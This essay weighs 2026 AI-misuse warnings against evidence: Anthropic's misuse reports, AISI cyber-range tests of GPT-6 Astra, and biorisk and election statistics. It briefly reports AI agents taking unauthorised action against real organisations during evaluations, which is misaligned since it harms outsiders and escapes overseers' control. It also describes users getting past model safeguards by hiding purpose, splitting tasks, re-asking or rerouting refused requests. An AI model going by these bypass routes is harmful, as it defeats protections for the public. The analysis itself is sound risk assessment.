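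None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. Anthropic thinks the change is in the cost of labour, which could matter a great deal even if no single attack becomes more sophisticated. Suppose a small charity's data are worth $500 to a criminal. If breaking in takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the charity is fairly safe. If an AI agent can do it for $50, the charity and thousands of others like it become targets, and the mass harm would consist of many separate harms.

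Anthropic hand-picked these cases from its own users, and it has a commercial interest in how they look, because reporting that it caught dangerous people makes its model look capable and its safeguards look good. But it also included some unflattering material, such as an operator who regained access within days of a ban.

Anthropic's attribution of the Russian campaign agrees with public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had also described the campaign's theft of data from hotel guests. This evidence makes it likely that the campaign happened as described, but it does not confirm how much of the work Claude did, which only Anthropic could see.

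### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of what attackers might do with it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Guru and colleagues describe the model as nearly as skilled as the best human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of widely used software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic also wanted time to study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards.

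This time outsiders could check the claim quickly, though the announcement was open to the same charge of publicity-seeking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI found that it was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. So Anthropic was right that the model was unusually capable, though the network was weakly defended and most attempts still failed.

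Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the simulation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI put the two models at a similar level. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that on cyber tasks the leading ones roughly matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that this lag might not hold for the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represented.

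The restriction was useful only if defenders used those months well. The security firm VulnCheck criticized the results. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. A ledger can lag behind actual repairs, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it.

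Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the restriction some support. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models or on its Fable models, which are available to the public with safeguards, and all the cyber cases involved weaker models. One Russian-speaking criminal, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

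A failed attempt to get past a precaution is better evidence that harm was prevented than anything in the GPT-2 episode, where OpenAI named no attack that the delay had stopped. "Possibly averted harm" is a reasonable label for this case. But nobody knows what the criminal would have done with the model, and the absence of known misuse is partly to be expected when few people can use a model and only its maker is looking for misuse.

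### The hardest practice network

OpenAI's warning about its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was more cautious. Before the release, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

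On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from tests on a new practice network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The table combines results from both sources.

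| Model | Runs that broke into the whole network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold much longer. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

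GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it can reliably break into this network, but this is only one network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no defenders were trying to stop them. A real company might notice an intruder during the 15 hours, but many have nobody watching at night.

Another outside test gave a less dramatic result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

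Security tests have themselves caused incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In one of AISI's evaluations, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Most cyber warnings have been about criminals and hostile states, but these incidents involved no malicious user.

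### Attacks outside the laboratory

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's capability in computer security does not translate directly into harm. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In September Martin reported that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

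On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the rise in flaws being discovered, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had reportedly used Artex, the most prominent of the hacking programs involved, against the European Commission.

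These statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can increase as attackers switch to AI tools, even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC gave no figures for either. It stressed that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability from the tools that a typical attacker would lack without them. It blamed the rise largely on publicly available hacking programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency hears from victims and does not sell AI models, so this is the best independent support for Anthropic's account that attacks are becoming cheaper and more frequent.

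Counts of software flaws are more precise but harder to interpret. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, much as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). If that share is constant, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. The number of victims may not have doubled, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against only one.

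An episode in October came closer to the feared disaster. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

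This too may be an averted harm, because the attacks on the decoys show that people were able and willing to attack, and the dates of the fixes and closures are known. AI initially helped defenders, since researchers used it to find the flaws before criminals were known to have done so. An intruder who avoided notice could still have entered many sites without anyone reporting it.

People were by now so nervous that they suspected AI whenever something failed. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of an attack or of any link between the outages. These failures should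 not count as fulfilled warnings. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to install fixes for flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this.

The warnings of June and November 2026 are unresolved because the "coming months" are not over. The NCSC has also forecast that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The agency uses "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 75%. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* omits this uncertainty and describes Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Newspapers similarly omitted OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2 in 2019.

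### Five cases in biology

The controlled trials on biological weapons tested what people could do with a chatbot, but could not show whether anyone was trying. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases from its own records, and said that to its knowledge no private company had done so before. All five involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, who had evaded the company's controls to reach Claude.

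In one case, virologists used a platform that served dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions. Claude's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform's developer then set the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third, someone had Claude draft a complete grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins and had stated medical aims.

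Anthropic does not assert that any of these people intended harm. A scientist who wants to recognise a dangerous strain of flu early may ask the same questions as one who wants to create it. Anthropic points out that most researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even an honest answer about intent might not settle the matter. Some details look suspicious, such as a researcher telling Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins vague in progress reports, but scientists can have other reasons for secrecy, including rivalry and the fear of losing access to Claude.

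AI seems to have made only a modest difference. In the bird flu project, Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis, study ideas and design, partly because the company's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a scientist some weeks, but the scientist still has to do the experiment. In the toxin cases, the filters mostly didn't block Claude from helping, because they were meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules.

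The warnings of 2023 were mostly that more people would become able to make a biological weapon. These cases neither confirm nor refute those warnings, because the scientists involved were already able, or nearly able, to make one. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

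Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and most of the biological details. It had good reasons, including the scientists' safety. It also concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for verified users, which it would run itself. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but Anthropic was recommending its own product as the solution to a problem it had reported.

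### Rockets, drones and targeting software

People had also used chatbots for conventional weapons work, which the best-known warnings about AI models rarely mentioned. Anthropic's report describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop software or plans for weapons, and in the other two they used it to buy restricted goods or gather intelligence.

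The group in northern Yemen got furthest. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket and two kinds of missile. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group got others through by hiding its purpose and splitting the work into pieces. It then fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

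A small team of freelancers in Russia built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese user developed a program for planning how to suppress an enemy's air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

In these cases Claude replaced scarce and expensive labour, which may be a bigger contribution than it made in the biological cases. But the users already had hardware and expertise, and armed groups in Yemen were firing missiles well before Claude could write guidance software. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group put a working weapon into service. The cases do not count as a "missed harm" because there are no known victims, though they could become one. Banning the accounts did not undo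 the work, since the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

When individuals commit violence, the police and courts provide evidence that does not depend on what an AI company chooses to publish. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. The Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

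In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors accused another man of supplying Bartkus with large amounts of a chemical used in the bomb. According to their criminal complaint against that man, records from an AI chat program showed that Bartkus had researched explosions.

There is no good reason to think that the chatbot made either attack possible. A special forces soldier has had better training in explosives than most people could get from ChatGPT, and Bartkus allegedly had a human accomplice who provided the materials. A chatbot may have saved the attackers time or made them more confident, but nobody can know how the attacks would have gone without it.

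More such cases will emerge whether or not chatbots help attackers. Roughly a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT every week by late 2025, so many attackers have probably used it, just as they have used search engines and maps. An attacker's use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it made the attacker more capable. The evidence would be stronger if investigators found that the attacker had failed to learn something elsewhere and then learned it from the chatbot.

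Companies sometimes notice a dangerous user but cannot tell how dangerous that person is. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 for activity related to violence. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT helped with the attack. But the ban did not stop the attacker, so the number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of how many attacks it prevents.

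## What the absence of a harm can show, and how to judge a new claim

No known deepfake has decided a national election, and nobody has reported an epidemic that AI helped to cause. These two absences are very different as evidence. The less likely a quiet period would have been if a warning were right, the more it counts against that warning.

### Quiet elections and quiet years

Suppose that each of 70 elections had a 10% chance of a deepfake that changed the winner. The chance that none of them had one would be 0.9^70, or about 0.06%. Anyone who held the 10% estimate before 2024 should have abandoned it by now. But someone who estimated 1% per election has little reason to change their mind, because 70 elections would then pass without a decisive deepfake about half the time.

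This calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that the elections were independent and that somebody would have recognised a decisive fake. Campaigners in different countries used much the same tools and platforms, so whatever protected one election probably protected others. If the 70 elections were equivalent to only ten independent ones, each with a 10% risk, the chance of recording no decisive fake would be 35%. If all 70 were independent but half of all decisive fakes went unnoticed, it would be about 3%. The counts from 2024 are still good evidence against a high risk per election, though weaker than a 0.06% chance would be.

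For epidemics, the experts' estimates of the annual risk were 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match virologists on a difficult test. By December 2026, four years had passed since the release of ChatGPT. The chance of four years without an epidemic is 98.8% at the lower risk and 94.1% at the higher one, so the quiet favours the lower estimate by only 1.05 to 1. For it to favour the lower estimate by 10 to 1, we would have to wait n years, where

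(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ = 10

which gives n ≈ 190.

Even a ratio of 1.05 to 1 overstates the evidence, because it assumes the same annual risk throughout the four years. AI only matched the virologists in April 2025, and if we count from then, the ratio is about 1.02 to 1. If the risk grows with each new model, the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones.

### How rare biological attacks are

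Biological attacks were rare before chatbots existed. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, puts the number at "less than a couple dozen" in all of history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Yet the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year.

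Biological attacks may be rare because hardly anyone with the skill wants to kill strangers with a disease. In that case, a chatbot that teaches the skill to ordinary people adds risk only to the extent that some of them want to kill this way. Attacks may instead be rare because plenty of people want to carry them out but lack the skill, in which case a good enough chatbot could be disastrous. Batalis points out that cybersecurity researchers can learn from a huge number of successful and failed attacks, whereas there have been too few biological attacks to show which obstacle matters.

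Laboratory skill isn't the only obstacle to causing mass harm. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. The cult had planned to spray the sarin, which could have killed hundreds or more, but instead punctured plastic bags of it with umbrella tips. An AI model that helped only with planning might have made that attack much worse, but most tests of AI and biology focus on laboratory work.

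Smaller attacks would be more informative than epidemics because they are more common. Suppose someone attempts a biological attack about once every four years, and AI doubles that rate. The chance of four years without an attempt falls from 37% to 14%, so four such years would be evidence against the doubling by 2.7 to 1. That is still weak evidence, but much stronger than 1.05 to 1. Failed plots and suspicious orders for materials would therefore be earlier signs of danger than an epidemic.

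### When a warning may have prevented the harm

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the claim that the warning prevented it deserves weight only if it implies something that could turn out to be false. For example, if a safeguard prevented the harm, the harm should be more common where the safeguard was missing.

Open-weight models allow such a comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two of them in mid-2026, in which safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. The other model, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released with safeguards in February. If the safeguards on Opus 4.6 were preventing a surge in attacks, the surge should have started some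 time after criminals could download GLM-5.2.

The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC partly blamed on cheap open models began in September, and this timing is mild evidence that safeguards had been preventing attacks. But some attackers were getting past closed models' controls anyway by using resold access. Price could also explain the rise, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. For better evidence, investigators would have to record which model attackers used and whether they had first tried one with safeguards.

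Of 375 specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein, only 3% have any safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of the high-performing ones with high potential for misuse are fully open. No known attack has followed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that safeguards on these tools are essential, because attacks are so rare and the tools are hard to use. The Transformer journalist, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-predicting tool, and soon got lost in the results.

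For a harm this rare, it makes more sense to test whether a precaution would stop an attempt. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but as of early 2026 American law did not require them to. Researchers could send harmless orders designed to look suspicious to suppliers that screen and to suppliers that don't, and count how many each group fills. This would show whether screening is a real obstacle, but not how many people would make an attempt without it.

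It also matters when someone proposes the comparison. A developer who says on release day "if our filters are working, misuse should move to unfiltered models of similar ability within a year" has made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, unlike one who waits a year and then says the filters must have worked.

### Which warnings people remember

Most people who follow AI have heard that OpenAI once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far fewer remember that Ajder and colleagues correctly predicted the spread of DeepNude in the same year. Suppose experts give 100 warnings and half are right. If people remember 20 of the 50 false alarms, because they made good headlines, and only five of the 50 correct warnings, because somebody quietly fixed the problem, 80% of the warnings they remember will be false alarms.

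Memory can also mislead in the other direction. After a disaster, journalists look for somebody who predicted it, and they will find someone if enough people are predicting disasters. Recording warnings in advance, as with the forecasts about biology, guards against both errors.

A speaker can also warn that one model could cause a catastrophe, see nothing happen, and say the same about the next. Each claim is about a new model, so the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute it. If the speaker only ever says "could", the whole series of warnings can't be proved wrong either, but probabilities would make it testable. Someone who gave each of 20 successive models a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should have expected about two, and would have had only a 12% chance of seeing none. After 44 models without a catastrophe, that chance would be 1%.

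Such a series of wrong warnings would be evidence of the speaker's poor judgement, but it would not show that the next model is safe. The next model is more capable, so someone who was wrong about ten weak models may still be right about it.

Reassurances go out of date too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, as TechInformed reported. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed such an attack in a simulation. Martin reported in September that attacks had not yet risen to match the security fixes, but in November the NCSC described a "marked rise". Both reassurances may have been accurate at the time. Repeating them in December 2026 as evidence of safety is the same mistake as treating a 2023 chatbot's limitations as permanent.

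### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for strong evidence. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The report does describe how companies have tried to deal with the dilemma through "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds safeguards it has chosen in advance if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

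I think this is sensible as far as it goes.

With an if-then commitment, the company and its critics can agree on the response before they know which product it will delay. But somebody still has to establish whether the condition has been met, and in biology a trial of 153 people could not settle that. According to TechInformed, the report also found little real-world evidence that these commitments work.

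Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the sceptics about election deepfakes, put less faith in estimating the risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for treating AI like earlier technologies that people managed to control. Insurers can price fire risk because they have records of many fires, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider probabilities of AI catastrophe a poor basis for policy, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

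They would rather have governments pay for research that reduces the uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to cope with harms that nobody predicted. Building resilience includes protecting democratic institutions, developing technical defences and taking measures that would help however AI turns out. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, and think these could make matters much worse.

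The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It still grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, partly because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell a 0.3% risk of an epidemic from a 0.5% one. But a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate of the risk, even if it never states one. Their objection is also much weaker for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide records like those insurers use to estimate risk.

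### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor also co-led a more practical proposal, which sets out six steps for judging how much risk an open-weight model adds. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Sexual deepfakes | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the people behind it | Individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures | Lone hackers, small groups and states |
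| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images | Attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere | Several layers of protection; rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Real incidents; users can adapt a model to depict a particular person | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
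| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, since defenders can use the same tools on their own systems |
| 6. State the assumptions | People will go on misusing models that are already public | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for sexual deepfakes and low for the search for flaws. The first judgement has held up well. The second was reasonable in 2024, but it depended on the assumptions in the last row. Martin reported that by the autumn of 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Because Kapoor and colleagues wrote their assumptions down, a reader can see which one is now in doubt and revisit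 that step, which would be much harder with a general statement that "the cyber risk is low".

The framework has two acknowledged limits. It covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, so it would not have found a harm that all the prominent warnings missed. It also does not weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to release one.

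### Why a small probability can justify a precaution

To decide on a precaution, one has to compare what it saves with what it costs. Let p be the probability of the harm in a given year, L the loss if it happens, s the share of the expected loss that the precaution averts, and C the precaution's annual cost. In money terms, the precaution is worth taking if

p × L × s > C

Suppose an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 0.3% chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is $3 billion a year. If compulsory screening of DNA orders would avert a tenth of this loss and cost $200 million a year (both figures are invented), it would save an average of $300 million a year, $100 million more than it costs. Yet even without screening, about 997 years in 1,000 would pass without an outbreak, and in each of them a critic could call the warning a false alarm.

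With these figures, screening breaks even at a probability of 0.2%, which was also the forecasters' median estimate after they saw the results of the Active Site trial. But a quarter of the forecasters had started with 0.005% or less, at which screening would save at most $5 million a year, and another quarter with 1% or more, at which it would save at least $1 billion. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whose estimate one accepts, which is a strong point in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor.

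One way around the disagreement is to choose precautions that are worth their cost even if the warning is wrong. A laboratory network that detects outbreaks early is useful against natural diseases too. If those benefits alone covered its cost, the network would be worth building whatever the probability of an AI-assisted attack. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the vast majority of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

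The formula is easy to abuse because making L a thousand times larger and p a thousand times smaller gives the same answer. A big enough imagined catastrophe would therefore justify almost anything. L, p and s all need supporting evidence, but people who propose precautions often leave out s.

False alarms also do harm that C doesn't include. If several quiet years lead half of the DNA suppliers to stop screening properly, s might fall from 10% to 5%. The annual saving would then be $150 million, less than the cost, even though the danger was the same as before. Restrictions on AI models can also keep useful tools from medical researchers and people who defend computer networks. A missed danger usually does more harm when nobody can reverse it. A developer can delay publishing a model's weights by three months, but can't take them back after publishing them. That is a reason to accept more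 false alarms before an irreversible step than before a reversible one.

### Questions for a new claim

Someone who hears that a current AI model would enable mass harm could ask:

1. Which model is the claim about, who would use it, what would they do, to how many people, and by when?
2. Is the danger in this model as the public can use it, in a version without safeguards, or in a successor?
3. How much could the same people already do with other tools, including other AI models?
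4. What did the test or study measure, and how did it differ from the real crime?
5. What else would an offender need, such as an audience, a laboratory or a way to avoid detection?
6. If the claim were true, how soon would the harm show up, and who would notice?
7. What would the proposed precaution cost, how much harm would it avert, and could people reverse it later?

A claim can do badly on some of these questions and still be true. The first few mostly test whether the claim is definite enough to assess, and the last can justify acting on a claim that is still uncertain.

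### The December 2026 findings on GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest practice network, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

OpenAI's "Critical" rating is a fairly definite claim about what the model can do. AISI's test supports one of the criteria for that rating and is good evidence for the claim. But the claim is about what could happen, and it includes no prediction of who would attack whom, when, or how many victims there would be.

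The danger is clearest in a version that the public doesn't have. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists, whose use it monitors. These safeguards are imperfect. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests the earlier GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI might ban the account before then.

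The comparison with existing tools is incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never got through, so the newer models can do substantially more than earlier AI. But AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. A skilled team might also have broken in, though for far more than the $168 that a typical run cost. Some coverage compared the model's fastest run, about five hours, with the five months AISI needed to build the network, but that comparison is meaningless because building a network and breaking into it are different tasks.

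The network differed from a real company's in ways that mostly made the task easier. Besides the lack of defenders and the setup error, AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security fixes from recent months. The network was also small and had no cloud services, and the models only had to recover one administrator's scrambled password. But they had no internet access and no human to guide them. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", Thesis9 reports, and expects that better tools or a bigger budget would improve them.

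A criminal would also need to stay unnoticed and make money from the break-in. The NCSC has found that the AI hacking programs now in use are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. The test gives little evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra would be harder to detect, because nobody was watching for intruders.

Unlike an epidemic, a large rise in cyberattacks would show up quickly. The 204 nationally significant incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review come to about 17 a month. If AI doubled that rate, the increase would probably stand out within a month or two, since chance alone would rarely turn 17 into 34. This assumes that the incidents are mostly separate, which isn't the case when one flaw exposes many organisations at once. The lack of a disaster so far doesn't support any conclusion, though, because the model had been public for less than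 three weeks and only with safeguards.

The evidence will be more informative once people can download an equally capable model, which will be between mid-March and mid-June 2027 if open-weight models keep to their recent lag of four to seven months. Meanwhile, the main precaution is to fix known security weaknesses, which costs little compared with the possible loss. According to Martin, the NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. An organisation that fixes its weaknesses now will also be safer from human criminals, even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

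If serious incidents haven't risen by the end of 2027, some people will say the warning was a false alarm and others that it worked. Investigators could help settle the argument by comparing organisations that followed the NCSC's advice with similar ones that didn't. The warning would look like a false alarm if attackers using capable open models had left both groups alone. If they had broken into many more of the organisations that ignored the advice, the warning would deserve some credit for the attacks that failed.
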